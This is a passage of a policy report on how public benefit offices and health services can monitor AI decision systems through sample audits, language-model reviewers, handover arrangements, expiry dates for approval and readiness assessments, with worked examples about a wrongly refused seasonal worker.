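Suppose 5% of refusals are normally wrong, and the mistake about seasonal wages adds 16 wrong refusals a month. About 21 of 120 monthly refusals are then wrong, or 17.5%. If the office raises an alarm when it finds four or more errors in its monthly sample of 20, it will have a false alarm in fewer than 2% of normal months. It has about a 47% chance of catching the fault in any one month and an 85% chance of catching it within three. By the end of the third month, 48 seasonal workers will have been wrongly refused because of the mistake.

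The office could have found the same fault in the first month, with a few hours' work, by checking the approval rate for seasonal workers, but only if it had chosen that group in advance. The audit would also catch a mistake about widows, sold cars or misspelt names, if it was common enough to appear in a sample of 20 cases.

Small samples become more informative as cases accumulate. The U.S. Department of Labor's specimen *Denied Claims Accuracy Rates Report* gives an error rate of 13.7% from 178 completed cases, with a margin of six percentage points either way. The benefit office would accumulate 240 cases in a year. If 5% were wrong, it would know its yearly error rate to within about three percentage points, which is enough to tell whether the system is much worse than the year before.

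The person who checks a refusal should not be the one who made it, and should decide the case before seeing the system's recommendation. A reviewer who sees the recommendation first may accept it, as the original caseworker did. The reviewer also needs information from outside the file. For the fruit picker, a phone call asking which months they work would be enough.

Some applicants will be hard to reach. In the US unemployment audits for 2024, investigators completed audits of 98% of the sampled refusals but did not interview the claimant in 41% to 56% of them, depending on the type of refusal. They could use employers and other records instead. An office in a district where most work is informal has fewer such sources, and should record the cases it could not settle as unsettled. If it counts them as correct, its error rate will look too low.

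### Can a language model review the records?

A small team cannot read every exchange in a service like PROMPTS. When mothers began replying to its automatic appointment reminders, Jacaranda hired nurses to answer them. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) reports that the service once received fewer than 100 questions a day and now receives 15,000. Spending one minute on each would take 250 hours a day. One solution is to have a language model read all the exchanges and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

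It is still unclear how far to trust such a reviewer. A participant at the NIST workshops asked how human labelling should fit with a "model as a judge", and Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-checked monitoring among the open questions. Without ground truth, a reviewing model is as hard to check as the system it reviews.

AI Consult, which reviews clinicians' notes, gives an idea of the accuracy to expect. In Penda's 2025 study, a red signal was a good reason to read a record, but about a fifth of the visits marked green still contained a diagnostic error. Newer models may well do better. Each agency would still need to test a reviewer on its own records, because accuracy on Kenyan clinical notes is weak evidence of accuracy on benefit files.

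A made-up example shows what the benefit office might gain. Suppose 21 of its 120 refusals in a month are wrong, and a language model flags 80% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Language model flags it | Language model passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 17 | 4 | 21 |
| Correct refusals | 10 | 89 | 99 |
| Total | 27 | 93 | 120 |

Caseworkers who investigated all 27 flagged cases would spend about 86 hours and find 17 wrongful refusals. The random sample takes 64 hours and finds three or four. The model would help the office correct more families' cases. But the office would not know that the model had missed another four wrongful refusals unless people also checked some of the cases it did not flag. If the office dropped the random sample, a decline in the model's accuracy would look like an improvement in the benefit system, because the number of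 flagged cases would fall.

Average accuracy can also hide poor performance in some languages. Most language models were trained on far more English than Kinyarwanda or Twi, so they may misunderstand a caseworker's notes or an applicant's letter in those languages. Jacaranda adapted its model for African languages and contexts and trained it on millions of real conversations with mothers, which a district office can't do. If the reviewing model found 80% of wrongful refusals in files written in English but only 40% in files written in a local language, the families least able to argue their case in English would get the weakest protection. The office should score the reviewing model separately for each language, using cases that people have already checked.

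The model's fees are likely to be the smallest part of the cost. AI Consult cost about four US cents per patient, and at that rate reviewing 120 refusals a month would cost about $5. Long case files would cost more, but probably much less than the 86 hours of investigation. Someone would also have to write the reviewer's instructions and retest it whenever the provider changed the model. Sending case files to an outside company also raises legal questions, especially in countries such as Rwanda that restrict storing personal data abroad.

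The most serious weakness of using one model to review another is that both may make the same mistakes. Suppose a benefit system and its reviewer each get 20% of difficult cases wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in 4% of those cases (0.2 × 0.2). If they always made the same mistakes, both would be wrong in 20%, and the review would catch none of the system's errors. Two tools built on the same language model are likely to fall between these two cases.

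Choosing a reviewer from a different provider would reduce this overlap, but would not help if both models read the same wrong information. If the file contains only a wage of 240 units and an income limit of 100, any competent model will agree with the refusal. The office should give the reviewer the full application and the allowance rules, but not the system's income estimate. If the fruit picker wrote on the form that the work lasts three months a year, the reviewer could calculate an average of 60 units a month and flag the case.

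## What should be arranged before the implementing team leaves?

The benefit office's six monthly checks take about 90 hours. While the charity's engineers are there, they will probably notice a missed check. After they leave, the checks will continue only if a particular organisation has agreed to do them and has the people, money and access it needs.

### Who should keep watch?

The provider knows the model best and can compare many customers at once. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers of health tools track drift and stability while the organisations using the tools check whether they are safe in daily work. It also warns that data held separately by each organisation may limit this monitoring. Many providers have no monitoring plan. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites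 a review of AI health tools registered with the FDA, the US medical device regulator, in which only 9% included a plan for surveillance after deployment. A provider also has little to gain from discovering that its product refuses eligible families.

The office holds the files, knows the allowance rules and can phone applicants. But it has no statistician, and a manager who has just reported faster payments may not want to look for wrongful refusals.

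A shared regional team could supply the missing skills. If ten offices used the same system and each checked 20 refusals a month, the team would have a combined sample of 200, enough to catch a doubling of the error rate in most months. It would be much worse at finding a fault in one office. If the mistake about seasonal wages affected only one of the ten, the combined sample would contain 12 or 13 errors instead of the usual 10 and would set off the alarm in only about one month in eight, so each office would still have to look at its own 20 cases.

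From 2010, federally funded regional centres in the United States helped small and rural medical practices adopt electronic health records. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2014, 89% of participating practices had adopted at least part of a records system, compared with 58% of other practices. The gap may partly reflect keener practices being more likely to join, and helping practices adopt software is a different job from monitoring it for years. The article argues for a similar network for AI, and some of its authors are involved in a pilot of one.

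According to *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025), institutions that use the same language model could monitor its abilities together without exchanging data or models, if they documented and logged their use in a standard way.

An independent public body, such as the national auditor, has the least reason to hide a fault. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) recommends that the group reviewing a hospital's AI failures be independent of developers and vendors and have the authority to assign and track corrections. A national auditor usually has the independence but not the authority, and may visit at most once a year.

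| Who monitors | Skill | Cost | Control of data | Conflict of interest | After a funding cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Knows the model, but not the district | Low per customer, usually part of a fee | Records go to a company | Strong | Stops when the contract does |
| Operating agency | Knows the rules and the families, but rarely statistics | About 90 hours a month | Stays in the office | Moderate, since it would be finding its own mistakes | Continues if the ordinary budget pays for it |
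| Shared regional team | Can afford a specialist | Lower per office, but someone has to pay for the team | Needs an agreement between offices | Low, unless the provider pays | Fragile if a donor pays |
| Independent public body | Varies widely | High per visit | Often has a legal right to see files | Lowest | Fairly safe, though governments sometimes squeeze auditors' budgets |

Dividing the work among four parties looks most workable. The office would run the monthly checks and make the decisions, a regional team would help with the analysis, the provider would announce changes and make repairs, and the auditor would check that the others do this. If there is money for only one of the four, it should go to the office, because it can phone a family or stop following a recommendation the same day.

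### Local ownership and the shortage of staff

The aid cuts of 2025 are the best argument for local ownership, since health ministries' own systems seem to have survived better than donors' systems. Karim (2026) writes in *The aid collapse is a stress test for locally built health tech* that most digital health infrastructure in poorer countries was "rented" and never owned. A donor paid for a platform, an outside organisation built it, and it stopped working when the funding ended. Karim cofounded a Bangladeshi health platform and so has an interest in promoting locally built systems, but the description fits the US HIV database that went offline almost overnight.

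*Foundations & Futures* (2026), a consultation draft from the public health organisation Vital Strategies, reaches a similar conclusion from a scan of 63 countries and interviews with health ministries, funders and others. It reports that countries relying on fragmented or donor-led platforms go through repeated cycles of pilots and dependency. But it also describes the digital health workforce as thin, and a government can own a system without employing anyone who can check it.

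Even rich countries have this problem. Gulamali and colleagues cite a study in which only 61% of US hospitals checked most or all of their AI products locally for accuracy, and 44% checked them for bias. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review focused mainly on the United States, reports that most hospitals lack the infrastructure and trained staff to govern AI. A district office with no technical post is unlikely to do better on its own.

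Programmes may still depend on outside money after they come under local control. *From External to Local*, which describes the handover of a health project in Mozambique, predicts that this will become more common. According to ICTworks' *We Must Invest in Locally-owned Health Data Systems* (2025), the developers of the DHIS2 software also depend on global health funders, but are moving towards contributions from the countries that use it, so that the cost appears in national budgets.

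Both arguments are sound, and together they support local control with outside help. The office should own the accounts and records and decide whether to stop using the system, but it can hire or borrow statistical expertise.

### An official, a budget and a contract

The office should start by naming an official who can stop the system, because the later arrangements need someone to approve them. The appointment should be in writing, name a deputy, and allow the official to act the same day without asking the ministry. It should also specify when the official must make a decision. For example, if the monthly sample of 20 refusals contains four or more errors, the official could have a week to decide whether to continue, restrict or stop the system, and to record the reason.

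*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for deciding when an AI system may operate, adds a useful rule: if a system could do serious harm, the person who approves it should be neither its owner nor its evaluator. In a small office, the approver may have to be a manager from the next district.

The budget should also protect a post, or a fixed number of hours, for monitoring. Four caseworkers have 600 hours a month, and with the system they need about 400 of them to handle applications. Monitoring takes 90 hours and the practice cases done by hand take 40, which leaves 70 to spare. But a finance ministry that looks only at applications will see 200 idle hours and may leave another post empty. Three caseworkers would have 450 hours for 530 hours of work, and they would probably drop monitoring first, because no applicant is waiting for it. Monitoring uses only 11% of the roughly 800 hours a month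 that the system saves the office.

Before the donor leaves, the office should be paying for monitoring from its ordinary budget, at local salaries. *The impact of loss of PEPFAR support on HIV services* describes health facilities in Uganda where people felt that services had become narrower and worse after the US HIV programme withdrew. One reason was the loss of extra staff the programme's partner organisations had hired.

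The engineers then transfer the accounts and documents, but it is hard to know whether the transfer has worked. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that delivering records does not establish that the recipients understand them. It proposes asking the receiving group to find the right expertise, explain what the system is for, apply what they know and identify unresolved questions. At the benefit office, a caseworker who had no part in the project could try to export last month's decisions, restore a backup and explain why the system refused a particular applicant. The engineers should watch and say nothing. The instructions need more work wherever the caseworker gets stuck.

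The contract should cover what happens after the engineers have gone. Above all, the office has to be a party to it. If the provider's only contract is with the charity, the office may have no claim on anyone once the project closes. Useful terms would include:

- a fixed price and deadline for correcting errors
- notice of model changes, sent to an address that several staff read
- a full copy of the logs and settings in a format that other software can open
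- a year of paid telephone support
- permission for auditors to test the system

*The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns AI in city planning, also recommends drift tests, documentation of each version, and a new approval after any material change to the data, model, interface or purpose. The donor can enforce the whole list by holding back part of the final payment until the office has shown that it can manage alone.

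### A trial absence

The office can test whether its staff can monitor the system alone by having the engineers withdraw for perhaps three months while they are still under contract. During the trial, the engineers make no repairs unless the office asks, and staff log every request for help. If staff phone nine times in the first month and five of the calls are about the employment records, the office knows which instructions are missing.

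Three months without a reported fault could mean that the office is monitoring the system well, that nothing went wrong, or that nobody checked. The engineers should therefore plant a few faults in a test copy of the system, such as a renamed wage column or an altered income limit. The office passes if its next monthly checks find the faults and the named official makes a sensible decision about them. A trial in months 16 to 18 of a two-year project would leave six months to fix any weaknesses and repeat the trial.

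Some events are too rare to expect in a three-month trial. The trained caseworker may resign in the second year, or the provider may retire the model. The office can rehearse the resignation by sending that caseworker on leave for two weeks during the trial, and the model's retirement by having a colleague run the reference cases on a different model version.

### What planned donor exits found about gradual withdrawal

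No study appears to have tested a trial absence with an AI system. *Sustaining Development* (Rogers and Coates, 2016) provides the nearest evidence. It followed 12 food aid projects in Bolivia, Honduras, India and Kenya for two to three years after they closed. Success at closing did not reliably predict lasting benefits. Projects were more likely to last if they withdrew gradually and local groups had already worked independently. In Kenya, most of the savings and loan groups were already running themselves before the project left, and they continued and expanded afterwards.

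Water committees in Bolivia and Honduras, by contrast, did not start organising water-quality tests after the aid project closed. They had technical and managerial training, a supply that people valued and paid for, and an understanding that the tests were important. But the aid organisations had arranged the tests until the end, and the committees had never organised one. The same could easily happen with an AI system, with staff using it every day and nobody checking it. The study had no randomly chosen comparison groups, so other differences between projects may explain part of the pattern.

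The best-documented handover is that of Avahan, an HIV prevention programme in India started in 2003 by the Gates Foundation, one of the partners in Horizon1000. Avahan paid local organisations to run about 200 projects for sex workers, men who have sex with men, transgender people and people who inject drugs. The foundation then transferred the projects to the government in three rounds. Bennett, Singh and colleagues (2015) compared the rounds in *Transitioning a Large Scale HIV/AIDS Prevention Program to Local Stakeholders*.

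| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of projects | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Preparation began | 1–3 months before | 6 months before, on average | 9 months before, on average |
| Reserve supplies or funds | Not planned | In two states | For all projects |
| Support afterwards | Not planned | Agreed in advance | A standard package |
| Managers who said it went smoothly | No survey | 79% | 93% |

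In 2009, government contracts often arrived months late, and projects ran short of cash and supplies. Some outreach workers did not know a handover was happening. For the later rounds, Avahan appointed transition managers to manage the handover. Contact with the people served and the supply of condoms were then maintained for at least six months. But about 30% of projects ran out of condoms or medicines within a few months, and 63% had their budgets cut. Community members were less happy than managers and felt that the programme had narrowed to clinical work.

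Bennett and colleagues do not claim that better preparation caused the smoother rounds. By 2011 the two sides had also had two more years to build trust, and India's government had the money and the desire to take over. A ministry with neither could still fail after nine months of preparation.

A companion analysis, *The Avahan Transition* (Ozawa, Singh and colleagues, 2016), gives some statistical support for preparation. Before handover, the researchers scored 80 projects on 15 items, such as whether they already used the government's budget rules and reporting forms. Projects with higher scores reached more people and distributed more condoms in the six months after handover, although the researchers had data on reach for only 55 projects and on condoms for only 64. The scores did not predict whether a project kept Avahan's working practices a year later.

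Monitoring seems to have survived the handover anyway, though the evidence is managers' own reports. Almost all managers said their projects still regularly used data to track progress, and most of those who had noticed a change thought it was for the better. The Indian projects moved to a government that had its own supervisors and forms, and most had adopted the forms before the handover, whereas the water committees took over a task that someone else had always done.

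Wider reviews are less conclusive than their recommendations suggest. Milenova, Thusini and colleagues (2025) found monitoring and evaluation in all 23 articles they reviewed for *Exit strategies for health interventions in low- and middle-income countries*, and described "pause points" at which some programmes stopped to reconsider their plans. But they collected no data on outcomes and excluded programmes without an exit or sustainability plan, so the review cannot show that planning works. *The impacts of donor transitions on health systems in middle-income countries* lists the relationship between planning and results as a question for future research.

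There is stronger reason to fear a sudden exit. In Bucharest, HIV prevalence among people who inject drugs rose from 1.1% in 2009 to 53% in 2013. *Navigating US global health aid cuts* (Bharali, Yamey and Ogbuoji, 2025) attributes the increase to the Global Fund's abrupt departure from Romania in 2010, though a comparison over time cannot rule out other causes.

People also have to believe that the donor is leaving. *The sustainability of public health programs following donor transition* compares two exits in Uganda. Participants in a maternal health project appreciated the ample notice, while local stakeholders in the other case expected the US HIV programme to resume aid. Benefit office staff who expect the engineers back next year have little reason to learn to repair a data feed.

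### An expiry date

After a project ends, its software usually keeps running until somebody decides to stop it. If the approval has an expiry date, the office must stop using the system after that date unless the responsible official has renewed the approval in writing.

Governments already require formal approval for some other technology to stay in use. NIST guidance requires a valid authorisation before a US federal information system starts or continues to operate. A French law allowed a surveillance network for the Paris Olympics but required the network's removal unless a new law was passed by 31 March 2025, according to The Connexion's *Debate over whether to keep Olympic surveillance system in Paris*. The prime minister's office was preparing a report on the network's performance before the deadline. For public-sector AI that makes decisions about people, *Discrimination, artificial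 intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests evaluating the system after about three years and possibly abolishing it if the results disappoint.

*R-BED* is stricter about evidence. It states that "An expired authorization is no authorization", and a major change to the system, such as a new model, can trigger a review before the expiry date. For a claim about an error rate, the office must set the maximum acceptable rate before testing. It may renew the authorization only if the upper end of the test's confidence interval is at or below that maximum.

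Suppose the benefit office decides that no more than 10% of refusals may be wrong, and checks 240 in a year. If it finds 12 errors, the rate is 5% and the upper limit is about 8%, so it can renew. If it finds 20, the rate is 8.3% but the upper limit is about 12%, so it would have to check more cases or restrict the system. *R-BED*'s time limits and thresholds are illustrations, and nobody appears to have tested whether its rules prevent harm.

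An expiry date could cut off a useful service by accident. The official whose signature is needed might be ill, or the post might be vacant after an election, and half of each month's applications would then join a queue.

A partial expiry would do less damage. The system could keep recommending payments while caseworkers assessed every recommended refusal by hand. In a normal month, that would take 104 × 3 + 296 × 1 = 608 hours, just over the four caseworkers' 600. They could not do this for long and would have no time for monitoring, but most families would still get paid. For a clinical tool, the equivalent might be a short extension with a daily review by a senior clinician.

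Renewal can also become a formality that an official signs without reading. US policy offers a partial remedy. According to Tenable's *CA 6*, federal agencies that continuously monitor a system can use that work to meet the requirement to reauthorise it every three years. An office that had done its monthly checks could likewise attach 12 sets of results and renew in an afternoon. Without those results, the official would have a good reason to refuse. The first expiry could fall six months after the engineers leave, while the year of telephone support is still running.

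### Is the institution ready?

A model can pass every technical test and still go to an office that cannot look after it. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, therefore propose assessing the institution as well. They ask about five things before a system expands:

- whether there is a clear route to approval, and the system fits daily work
- whether the institution can lawfully get enough representative data
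- whether qualified people can review the results and overrule them
- whether there is money for maintenance after the pilot
- whether the institution has settled matters such as consent and appeals

The answers lead to a decision about whether an institution is unready or is ready for internal tests, a limited pilot or wider use. Legara and colleagues deliberately avoid a single score because missing legal permission could block a system completely, while a shortage of trained operators might only limit it to a few sites.

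The scheme came out of two projects in a large public school system. One estimated young children's body measurements from photographs to identify those who might need help. Its team collected data and built an early model within two months, but then needed more than six months to arrange access to more schools. The other analysed recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. Before that project could expand, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see the risk scores, a route for referring children to specialists, and a plan for changes of leadership. Neither project had gone beyond a limited pilot when the paper appeared.

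Nobody has yet validated the scheme, as Legara and colleagues acknowledge. They call for independent teams to try it in other sectors and countries. The five questions came from the two projects, so they would be expected to explain why those projects stalled. A proper test would assess many institutions in advance and then see which ones were still running and checking their systems years later.

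The Avahan scores are the closest to such a test, although the programme involved no AI. They suggest that assessing readiness before a handover can be worthwhile, but a high score would not guarantee that a particular practice lasts. Legara and colleagues also suggest a matching assessment of the provider or delivery team, covering maintenance, incident response and knowledge transfer. This would be useful at a handover because an office could be ready to report a fault to a provider that had no staff to fix it.

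### When is it right to refuse?

These conditions all take time to arrange, and people may go without help in the meantime. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year. If the 2025 study's result held across all its clinics, a six-month delay to AI Consult would have meant roughly 14,400 more treatment errors. It is unclear how many of those errors would have hurt anyone. A delay could be much more serious in the refugee camps in Chad, which had no radiologists.

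Strict rules may also keep AI out of the places with the fewest alternatives. Gulamali and colleagues argue that if regulators require local validation before they fund help with it, poorer health providers will be unable to use AI. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* makes a similar point about clinics that serve poor and rural patients. It recommends keeping core protections, such as review by a clinician, while phasing in audits and sharing resources.

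Whether it is worth delaying a tool's launch to set up monitoring depends on the length of the delay. Suppose a screening tool finds 20 tuberculosis cases a month that nobody would otherwise find, and has a 30% chance over the next few years of developing a fault that makes it miss half of them. The fault would last 24 months without monitoring and three months with it, so monitoring would allow the tool to find an average of 0.3 × 10 × 21 = 63 more cases. A two-month delay would be worthwhile because it would miss only 40 cases, but a six-month delay would miss 120. Even the faulty tool would find ten more cases a month than no tool, provided that clinics don't stop other tests because they trust it.

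In many services the choice is less stark, because monitoring can begin alongside the tool. A clinic can start with a few sites, test the tool from the first week on stored images with known diagnoses, and add the other arrangements during the pilot. Outside support should end on the planned date unless the office fails its trial absence, in which case the donor should extend the support or shrink the system to what the office can manage.

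A small pilot does not protect people enough when a single error can seriously harm someone. *R-BED* notes that limiting the percentage of people exposed restricts the scale of a harm but does not prevent it. For example, an automatic fraud system that covers only 5% of claimants can still falsely accuse people in that group.

Refusal is easiest to justify when people already have a workable service, the system can take something away from them, and they may not discover a mistake in time to reverse it. It is hardest to justify when there is no other service and a person can check the system's advice. The table applies these criteria to four kinds of system.

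| System | Without monitoring on the first day |
|---|---|
| Automatic findings of fraud or debt, as in MiDAS and Robodebt | Refuse. Staff can go on deciding cases, and a wrong finding can ruin someone. |
| Recommendations to refuse a benefit | Refuse to let the system influence refusals. It can still help to speed up payments. |
| Screening where no specialist is available | Allow a limited start, with regular tests on known cases and a date for the remaining checks. |
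| Appointment reminders | Allow. Count undelivered messages, and keep the clinic's usual way of contacting patients. |

Following the second row would save the benefit office less time than it hoped, because caseworkers would still assess possible refusals themselves. It would also have spared the fruit picker. Once the monthly sample was running and the official had the authority to act on it, the office could let the system recommend refusals too.
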